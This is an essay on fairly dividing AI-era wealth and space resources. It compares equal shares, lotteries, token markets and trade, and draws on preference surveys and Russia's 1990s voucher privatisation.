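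With three or more people, the conflict returns even if the stock is fixed. Suppose there are 100 units of each good and Dora starts with the other 91 of each. Her satisfaction is her land plus three times her energy, which comes to 364. In the exchange she supplies 16 units of land and receives 5.56 of energy, which raises her satisfaction to 364.68. After Bruno's gift, Dora still has more of both goods than Alma, so a further gift of 0.01 land and 0.3 energy from Dora to Alma satisfies the transfer principle. Dora ends up with 363.77, Alma with 52.09 and Bruno with 38.49. All three are worse off than before, although the total amounts of land and energy have not changed.

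Ranking the principles doesn't solve the problem. A government that always follows the Pareto principle where it applies, and uses the transfer principle only for the remaining cases, still approves every step and then prefers the start to the finish. A version of the transfer principle based on envy, in which goods move from the person envied to the person who envies them, has the same problem.

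Fleurbaey and Trannoy propose scoring whole divisions instead of judging transfers one by one. To score a division, they imagine a stock with the goods in some fixed proportion. People divide this stock efficiently, nobody gets more of everything than anyone else, and nobody prefers their imaginary bundle to their real one. The score is the size of the largest stock that meets these conditions. With equal amounts of land and energy in the imaginary stock, Alma and Bruno score 5.40 at the start, 5.04 after Alma's gift and 5.05 at the end. By this measure the first gift makes the division worse, which seems right, since Alma loses 4.01 on her scale and Bruno gains only half a point on his. But somebody has to choose the proportion of land to energy, and a different proportion can change the ranking.

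A later paper, *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006), argues that this kind of approach can partly preserve the idea that a person with more of everything is better off. But it can't preserve the original promise of making reforms fair without asking what people want. Ignoring preferences makes more sense if nobody knows them, or if using them would be wrong. As an example of the second case, Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention the black market in kidneys, where the price reveals what poor people will accept but hardly anyone thinks that price should guide policy.

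A society can still choose one good division and keep it. The equal-income market, for example, is efficient and leaves nobody with less of everything than someone else. But the result matters more for AI wealth because governments will probably divide it through a long series of taxes and grants, each judged on its own.

### Why everyone may prefer a different lottery

Lotteries have a similar weakness when the prizes differ. Suppose Ines, Jack, Kemi and Luis have equal claims to four sites on a newly settled planet, and each will get one. Under random priority, they choose in a random order, each taking their favourite remaining site. Universities often assign student rooms this way, and Amsterdam uses the method for secondary school places.

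Random priority seems hard to fault, because everyone has the same chance of choosing first and no exchange of sites afterwards could help one person without hurting another. But Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, found a case in which all four people would prefer a different lottery. Ines and Jack rank the sites A, B, C, D. Kemi and Luis rank them B, A, D, C. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, set out the chances, which are the same for all four:

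| Lottery | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Coin toss between two plans | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In one order out of six, Ines and Jack are the first two in line. One takes A and the other takes B, their second choice. In another sixth of the orders, Kemi and Luis come first, and one of them takes A, their second choice. Ines and Jack would trade their chances of B for Kemi and Luis's chances of A, but under random priority they can't. The same thing happens with C and D.

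The coin toss removes this waste. On heads, Ines gets A, Jack gets C, Kemi gets B and Luis gets D. On tails, Ines and Jack swap sites, and so do Kemi and Luis. Everyone has a better chance of their favourite site and no chance of their least favourite. This is an improvement however strongly they feel about the differences between the sites.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the probabilistic serial method, which finds such lotteries. Everyone collects chances of their favourite site at the same speed until they run out, then moves on to the next best. Ines and Jack each collect half the chances of A while Kemi and Luis each collect half the chances of B, and then the two pairs divide C and D in the same way.

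This kind of waste can't occur with three people or fewer, but it is common in larger problems. In *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, Manea (2009) proved that as the number of different objects grows, random priority wastes chances for nearly every combination of preferences. Manea also cites a study of New York school places in which about half the students would do better under probabilistic serial, 6% would do worse, and the rest would have chances that were better in some ways and worse in others. The waste becomes small when there are many copies of each object, as in a lottery for a million identical apartments, but it could be large in a lottery for a million different asteroids.

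The main advantage of random priority is that nobody gains by lying about what they want, whereas people can sometimes gain by lying under probabilistic serial if there are few copies of each object. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck 2025) shows that random priority is also the only rule that treats people with the same preferences equally, always produces an efficient result, and never makes a result less likely because people have come to like it more. These are good reasons to use it when officials can't find out much about what people want.

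However, rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose three people rank three sites in the same order, and each scores the best site as 1 and the worst as 0. Mina scores the middle site 0.9, and the other two score it 0.1. Random priority gives each person a one-third chance of each site, which is worth about 0.63 to Mina and 0.37 to each of the others. If Mina instead gets the middle site for certain and the others toss a coin for the remaining two, she gets 0.9 and they get 0.5 each. All three therefore prefer these unequal chances to equal ones.

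### How much people differ

These examples would matter little if real people's preferences were nearly the same. The best evidence on attitudes to risk is the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. Interviewers asked each person to make an imaginary choice between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger prize. If the person chose the gamble, the next sure sum was higher, and if not, it was lower. After five questions, the sure sum would be near a quarter of the prize for someone whose satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the money they receive, and near half for someone whose satisfaction is proportional to the money itself. The survey combined these answers with people's own ratings of how willing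 they were to take risks.

Differences between countries accounted for only 9% of the variation in risk-taking. The rest was between people in the same country, though some of that was measurement error. Even a very generous allowance for error would raise the share between countries to only about 27%, so letting each country choose its own rule would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Women were more cautious than men by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and older people were more cautious than younger ones. These average differences are modest, but they suggest that a lottery for AI wealth would on average be worth less to women and older people. Equal chances could therefore unintentionally favour men and younger people.

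The survey is a rough guide. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, tested the survey's questions on almost 2,000 people in five countries. Many answers correlated with people's choices when real money was at stake, but not always strongly. Kotschy and Sunde, in *Have Preferences Become More Similar Worldwide?*, find that preferences differ less between countries among people born more recently, which slightly weakens the objection for the future. Nobody has asked a representative sample to choose between one planet for certain and an even chance of two.

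Research on income and happiness shows how much the value of a fixed payment can vary with the recipient's income. *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* (Arslan, 2024) summarises a finding by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers that average happiness rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness. If money causes this pattern, a dividend of $40,000 a year would raise the happiness of someone who earns $10,000 about nine times as much as that of someone who earns $200,000. The pattern also has no income level beyond which happiness stops rising, although each further doubling takes twice as much money as the last.

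Killingsworth and colleagues also concluded that happiness stops rising at an income of about $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth of people. Arslan doubts this because they took the threshold from an earlier study instead of estimating it, and their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. The average pattern is therefore better evidence than the finding about the unhappiest fifth. Neither is strong evidence about preferences, since people can want things that don't make them happier.

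Surveys about AI wealth find broad support for sharing it and much less agreement about how. JUST Capital published its main result under the title *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*, 69% of 1,690 American adults in June 2026 supported making AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. A month later, the same polling company, Verasight, let people choose any of seven policies. Its *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular was a dividend for all Americans paid for by taxing AI companies and data centres, but only 39.9% chose it. Just 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. The two results are compatible because a person who supports a policy when asked about it alone may still not pick it from a list.

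The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they would want if AI did most of the work. Guaranteed jobs appealed to 52% and a guaranteed income to 39%. Many who chose jobs said work gave them purpose and company. They would find a cheque a poor substitute for a job, but a guaranteed job would be a burden to people who wanted to be free of work.

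Asked what they wanted for their community, 57% of survey respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Yet 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people. Most respondents distrusted their governments, so they may have wanted good services without believing that anyone would provide them. The survey recruited people online and two-thirds of them were under 35, so the percentages don't describe the world's population. Still, the answers show that what people want from the gains depends on who will deliver them, which a fixed description of their tastes would miss.

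The respondents also disagreed about equality. If money was short, 55% of this sample would depart from equal shares and give more to fewer people in real need. An argument based on need is much easier to make than Cara's.

### Should people answer for their own tastes?

Resourcists can accept all this evidence and still reject the objection, because they hold people responsible for their own tastes. If Cara wants a project that takes four-fifths of everything, others owe her no more for it than they owe Louis for his taste for claret. This reply works much better for some of the five ways in which preferences differ than for others.

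This reply works best when people simply want different goods. A coin collector with a fair budget can't complain that Roman coins cost more than seashells. But the reply requires that people be free to spend their budget as they like, so it doesn't justify giving Ana 45 far units that she is forbidden to exchange.

The reply applies to people who need more than others to reach the same satisfaction because they have expensive tastes that they endorse. It doesn't apply to Tom, because resourcists count his illness as a shortage of resources. Digital super-beneficiaries are an awkward case, because their designers, rather than the minds themselves, chose their needs. Charging the designers would be fair, but we would still have to decide what the minds should receive.

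People are also responsible for some of their wants about other people's shares, but not for all of them. If a homeowner wants a bigger house than his neighbour's, the neighbour has no duty to live in a smaller one. Bob's dislike of litter is different because his neighbour's litter harms him, and holding Bob responsible for his tastes would let the neighbour litter without making up for the harm.

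Whether a gamble is fair to people with different attitudes to risk depends on whether they could refuse it. Dworkin argued that winners could keep their winnings because the losers could have declined to play. A cautious person whose government divides the gains by lottery cannot decline. This is a good reason to prefer equal shares where they are possible, since people who enjoy risk can still gamble with their shares.

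The reply is least useful for the remaining difference, which is how quickly additional resources lose value to each person. Ana can defend equal shares by telling Cara that nobody made her want something so large, and Cara can defend a lottery by telling Ana that nobody made her so easy to please with a little. People may well have to live with their own tastes once a fair rule is in place, but Ana and Cara can't use that principle to decide which rule is fair, because it supports both equally well.

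## Whether trade between claimants answers the objection

The main reply to the objection is that claimants can start with equal shares and then trade, so Ana and Cara may not have to choose between an equal split and a lottery. If a share is worth little to its holder, someone else may want it enough to give something useful in return.

Suppose Ana and Cara each start with 5 near units and 45 far ones. Ana has no use for far units, and Cara doesn't care where her units are as long as she has 80. If Ana swaps her 45 far units for Cara's 5 near ones, both get everything they want.

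| Rule | Ana's satisfaction | Cara's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical split | 2.24 | 0 |
| Winner-takes-all lottery | 1.58 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Identical split followed by trade | 3.16 | 1 |

An equal-income market gives the same result. Nobody has to compare Ana's satisfaction with Cara's, because each woman does better by her own standards than under either simple rule.

### Trading chances

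Trade is harder between Ben and Cara because both want units of any kind. With 50 units each, Ben has half of what he could have and Cara has nothing she can use. She needs another 30 units but has only units to offer in exchange.

However, Cara can give Ben her 50 units in return for a 62.5% chance of getting 80. Ben ends up with 20 units if she wins and 100 if she loses, so he still has 50 on average. Cara's average satisfaction rises from 0 to 0.625. If they agree on a 60% chance instead, Ben's average rises to 52 and both gain.

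This is also better for Cara than an even chance of getting everything. If she won everything, she would have 100 units but could use only 80. By leaving the spare 20 to Ben, she gets better odds of getting the 80 she can use.

Trading chances helps even in the case where Ana and Cara seemed stuck, with all 100 units near Earth. Ana preferred an equal split, which gave her a satisfaction of 7.07, and Cara preferred a lottery, which gave her an average of 0.5. Suppose they agree that Cara has a 51% chance of getting 80 units and Ana gets whatever is left. Ana's average satisfaction is then 7.18 and Cara's is 0.51, so each does better than under the rule she would have voted for.

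Even with trade, though, Cara's project still requires a lot of resources. If she shares the 100 units with 99 people like Ben, she can trade her single unit for only a 1.25% chance of getting 80, and will almost certainly end up with nothing. A resourcist would think this fair, since her project would use up nearly everyone else's share.

### Hylland and Zeckhauser's market in chances

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, designed a market for goods that people can't split, partly with the allocation of Harvard students to halls of residence in mind. For sites on a new planet, it would work like this:

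1. Everyone scores each site and gets the same budget of one token, which is useless for anything else.
2. A central office sets a price for each site. A 40% chance of a site costs 40% of its price.
3. The office buys each person the mix of chances with the highest average score that they can afford. The chances must add up to 100%, and if two mixes are equally good, the office buys the cheaper one.
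4. The office adjusts the prices until people demand exactly the sites that exist.
5. A single lottery gives everyone one site, with the chances they bought.

For Mina and her two rivals, who ranked three sites in the same order, the best site costs 2 tokens, the middle one costs 1 and the worst is free. Mina buys the middle site for certain, and each rival buys a 50% chance of the best site and gets a 50% chance of the worst one for free. Trade therefore gives them the unequal chances that all three preferred to equal ones.

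Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that suitable prices always exist and that no other way of dividing the chances would improve one person's prospects without worsening someone else's. Before the draw, nobody envies anyone else's chances, for the same reason as in Dworkin's auction. After the draw, one of Mina's rivals will envy the other.

Equal budgets don't make everyone equally satisfied. In another of their examples, 21 people compete for three kinds of job with seven places each. Ten people get a 70% chance of the first kind, eight get an 87.5% chance of the second, and the three who prefer the third kind get it for certain. By Dworkin's measure this is fair, since the third kind has a price of zero.

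Equal budgets of tokens are a more reliable starting point for trade than equal shares. Suppose three people share one lakeside site and two inland ones, and only the first two people want the lake. With a token each, the first two each get a 50% chance of the lake and the third gets an inland site for certain. If each instead starts with a one-third chance of the lake and can sell it, no set of prices balances supply and demand. At equal prices, the first two want more chances of the lake than exist. If the lake costs any more than an inland site, they can't afford to increase their chances, so the third person has no buyer for their chance. The three might still reach a good deal by haggling.

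### Lies and hard bargains

People have a reason to lie when a market relies on what they say they want. In the earlier auction, Ana bought all 10 near units and Ben bought all 90 far ones. Suppose Ben pretends to like near units so much that he would spend nine-tenths of his budget on them. Their price nearly doubles, and Ana can afford only 5.3. Ben gets the other 4.7 and still buys all 90 far units with the last tenth of his budget, because nobody else wants them. Ana loses nearly everything she had gained from trade.

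The gains from lying shrink as the market grows. In an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser with three people and three positions, one person raises their average score from 53.3 to 55 by overstating how much they like the middle position. With 81 people and 27 places of each kind, the same person can only lose by lying. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) shows that the incentive to lie disappears in the limit as such markets grow. These results are reassuring for goods with many copies, such as similar apartments or star systems, but not for unique ones such as a holy city.

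Someone who trades privately can get a lopsided deal even without lying. If Ben is the only person Cara can trade with, he could offer her a 10% chance of 80 units in exchange for her 50. She would accept because she can't use 50 units, and Ben's average would rise to 92. If many people like Ben competed for her units, her chance would rise to 62.5%. For the reply to work, Cara therefore needs more than one potential buyer as well as permission to trade.

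### Claimants with nothing to trade

Two people like Ben have no reason to trade, since every unit is worth the same to both. But they also have no complaint about equal shares, because half the units give each of them half of what they could have, the same as they would get on average from a coin toss for everything.

The lack of trade matters more to Forethought, which asks whether bargains could produce a "mostly-great" future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines this as one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If ten groups have linear preferences and want incompatible things from the same galaxies, an equal division gives each group only a tenth of what it could have.

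Similar values can make this problem worse. Two religious groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Some groups could share the same resources instead of dividing them. If one wants blissful minds and another wants wise ones, a society of minds that are both might give each group 80% of what it wants instead of 50%. Forethought thinks such combinations are unlikely when each group has a very particular idea of the best use of resources.

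Bargaining early may help, because people who aren't yet rich still have satiable wants, and others can offer them a good deal while giving up little. If wealth later leaves them with mainly linear wants, where each additional unit of resources matters as much as the last, they will be much harder to satisfy.

Trade fails in a more troubling way when one person simply needs more than another, as Tom does. His illness leaves him half as satisfied as Lena with an equal share. Trade helps people who want different things or feel differently about risk, but Tom and Lena want the same good, so he can't offer her anything that would make her willing to help him. If justice requires helping him, somebody has to give him more at the start, for instance through Dworkin's insurance scheme.

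### Paying other people to behave differently

The equal-income theorem assumes that people care only about what they themselves receive, and so do Hylland and Zeckhauser. If Ana is horrified by what Ben does with his far units, owning every near unit won't comfort her, but she could pay him to stop. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that differences in people's moral views make possible.

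Suppose Ben fills his 90 far units with digital minds that suffer, only because using contented minds would leave him with 1% less of what he values. Ana can make up his loss by giving him 0.9 of her near units. Her satisfaction from her own share would fall from 3.16 to 3.02, which may be a small sacrifice for ending the suffering.

People who disagree completely about one issue can still trade if they agree about something else. In one of Ord's examples, one colleague plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out. Both colleagues like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. If one of them had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each. The website Repledge planned to match donations to the two main American parties in this way before the 2012 election,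 but it closed before making any trades, probably because of legal doubts.

Trust is the main practical obstacle. Inspections and penalties can help assure Ana that Ben has really switched to contented minds, but contract law can't assure her that he wouldn't have switched anyway. Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up.

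Ord argues that this is unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. That seems too optimistic, because a payment that ends one person's cruelty may be worth making even if the prospect of payment tempts several others to begin.

### Threats

Ben might threaten to create suffering minds only so that Ana will give him some of her near units not to. If knowing about these minds would lower her satisfaction by 1, she would give up as many as 5.3 of her 10 near units to prevent it. Giving up all 5.3 would leave her with 4.7, fewer than the 5 she would have had without any trade.

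A threat differs from a trade because the victim loses whether or not they give in. Ana would be better off if Ben could not threaten her at all. Forethought adds that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with worse values.

Threats that people carry out could be even more damaging. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. If a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good, the harm from spending 1% of all resources on carrying out threats would outweigh the good from the other 99%.

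A law against threats would be hard to apply, because a judge would have to determine whether Ben was cruel because it was convenient or because he wanted something from Ana in return for stopping. Banning extreme cruelty whatever the motive would be simpler, and Ana wouldn't have to give Ben anything to prevent it. But the ban would have to be narrow. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban things they value little but a minority values highly, which would prevent many good trades.

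Another way to reduce threats is to have fewer powers that can make them. In a 2026 discussion, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one commenter suggests that the United States and China agree to build a superintelligent AI together while neither knows which of them would win a race. The commenter worries that rival powers in space would engage in war, threats and wasteful competition as well as moral trade. But if power is concentrated, people without any have nothing to bargain with.

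### Bargains across two million years

Promises are much harder to enforce between galaxies. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will use some of his resources to create as much pleasure as possible, which is what Andy wants, and in return Andy will run digital copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl can't easily tell what Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, the news could take 2 million years to reach Earl, who would keep his side of the deal in the meantime.

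The superintelligent guards that Forethought proposes for every spacecraft could solve this problem. Earl and Andy could agree to let the guard in Andromeda inspect Andy's computers and enforce the contract on the spot. But the guard could not establish what Andy would have run without the deal, so the second problem of trust would remain.

The guards would also have to watch people closely. Giving the guards different designs would stop one flaw from affecting them all, but would make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. One failure might be enough for a colony to destroy everything within its reach. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would stop a colony from creating suffering.

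Most of the trades between Ana, Ben and Cara need much less enforcement. A swap of near units for far ones happens once, and Ben and Cara could hold their draw before anyone leaves Earth. After that, others only have to respect what each person owns. Enabling more deals like Earl and Andy's is a weak reason to create such powerful guards, and preventing conquest and extreme cruelty is a much better one.

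### Should people be able to sell their shares?

The epilogue of *AI 2040* lets people sell their claims on space, which would suit anyone who owns galaxies they will never use. One critic wants to forbid all such sales. The critic argues that resources in space will eventually determine how long people can live, so someone who sells a galaxy is selling part of their own future. The law already stops people from selling themselves, their organs or many of their pension rights. The ban would also cover indirect sales, such as using a galaxy as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years.

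The critic accepts that a ban would block some trades that benefit both sides, but expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share, even if they only mine it and send the output home. Mining wouldn't help Ana if she needs places near Earth rather than materials. If she and Cara had to keep identical shares, Ana's satisfaction would stay at 2.24 instead of rising to 3.16, and Cara's would stay at 0 instead of rising to 1. The original objection would therefore still apply in full under a complete ban.

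But the critic is right that selling space for money would let people buy it up with fortunes made before advanced AI. Hylland and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by using tokens that nobody could buy with outside money.

A government could likewise give each person an equal number of tokens, auction resources in space for those tokens, and then restrict the sale of the resources for money. Ana would get the near units, Cara would get the far ones, and Aschenbrenner could not use his savings to buy galaxies. People whose tastes changed later could swap resources or bid in further token auctions.

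### What happened to Russia's vouchers

The critic's main historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. The critic says most people sold cheaply and a few owners gained control within a decade. The evidence supports part of this account.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) describe Russia's voucher scheme in *Privatizing Russia*, written while it was still running. They were not neutral, since the scheme used some of their ideas. From October 1992, every Russian could collect a voucher for 25 roubles, then worth about 5 cents, and by the end of January people had picked up almost 97% of them. Owners could sell their vouchers, exchange them for shares at auctions or hand them to investment funds.

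Most people did not sell their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll from near the end of the programme in which 46% had invested their vouchers, 30% had sold them for cash, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them.

But the vouchers were cheap. In the first half of 1993 they mostly traded for less than $10. At auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 employees, was worth $16 million.

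Old machinery explains only part of the low share prices. Boycko and colleagues concluded that investors expected managers, workers and the state to take about 99% of the wealth that should have gone to shareholders. By this rough estimate, a $10 voucher bought a claim that would have been worth about $1,000 if the law had protected small owners. Banning the sale of vouchers would not have recovered any of the other $990.

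People who kept their stake often did badly too. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers, but their combined stake in the privatised companies was only roughly 6%. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 funds and found that they had little influence because managers and workers dominated the companies. Some unlicensed funds collapsed, and their directors disappeared with the money.

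Insiders would have dominated even if nobody had sold a voucher. A typical auction offered only about a fifth of a company's shares, and at most companies the managers and workers had already chosen to buy 51% at a very low price. In one small survey that Boycko and colleagues cite, insiders held about 70% of the shares and outside investors 14%.

The right to sell did help some investors build up large stakes. At ZIL, seven of them bought nearly all the 30% on offer. Boycko and colleagues welcomed such purchases because they hoped large outside shareholders would keep managers in check. According to *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization* (Radygin 1996), the programme only ever aimed to spread ownership temporarily.

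In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Kraakman, Black and Tarassova tried to explain why the rapid privatisation they had once supported failed. They concluded that rapid privatisation is likely to lead managers and controlling shareholders to enrich themselves at their companies' expense unless a country can already prevent this. Much of the most notorious concentration of ownership came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government pledged shares in a dozen companies to banks in return for loans.

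Russia's experience is therefore a better argument for protecting small owners than for stopping them from selling. Supporters of a ban could reply that claims on distant galaxies will probably be badly protected too. That may be true, but managers can loot a company just as easily if its shareholders aren't allowed to sell.

### Waiting periods, staged release and a minimum that nobody can sell

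A waiting period before people can sell would give them time to learn what their shares are worth. The price of a Russian voucher doubled after President Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993. It more than doubled again by early November, to over $20, after he dissolved parliament. People who sold at the start of 1993 missed both rises. But a delay hurts anyone who needs the money at once. It also doesn't stop a million shareholders from each selling a vote that seems worthless on its own.

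Releasing resources in stages limits what people can lose through one bad decision. If the first release is 10% of everything, someone who sells their whole share of it will still receive a share of the rest. This works only if courts refuse to enforce advance sales of later shares, since otherwise a desperate person could sell them all on the first day. Staged release is worst for people like Cara, who couldn't start her project until 80% of the resources were available.

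A better compromise is to let people trade most of their share but not a guaranteed minimum. This would cost Ana and Cara nothing when they swap near units for far ones. It would worsen the odds Cara could get from Ben, because she would have less to stake:

| Units that each person must keep | Cara's chance of getting 80 units |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 50% |
| All 50 | 0% |

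Ben still has 50 units on average in every row. A small minimum barely affects Cara's chances, and it would protect people with more ordinary wants from losing everything in a bad trade. It would not stop rich buyers from collecting everything above the minimum, so a government that wanted to prevent that would still have to bar outside money from the market.
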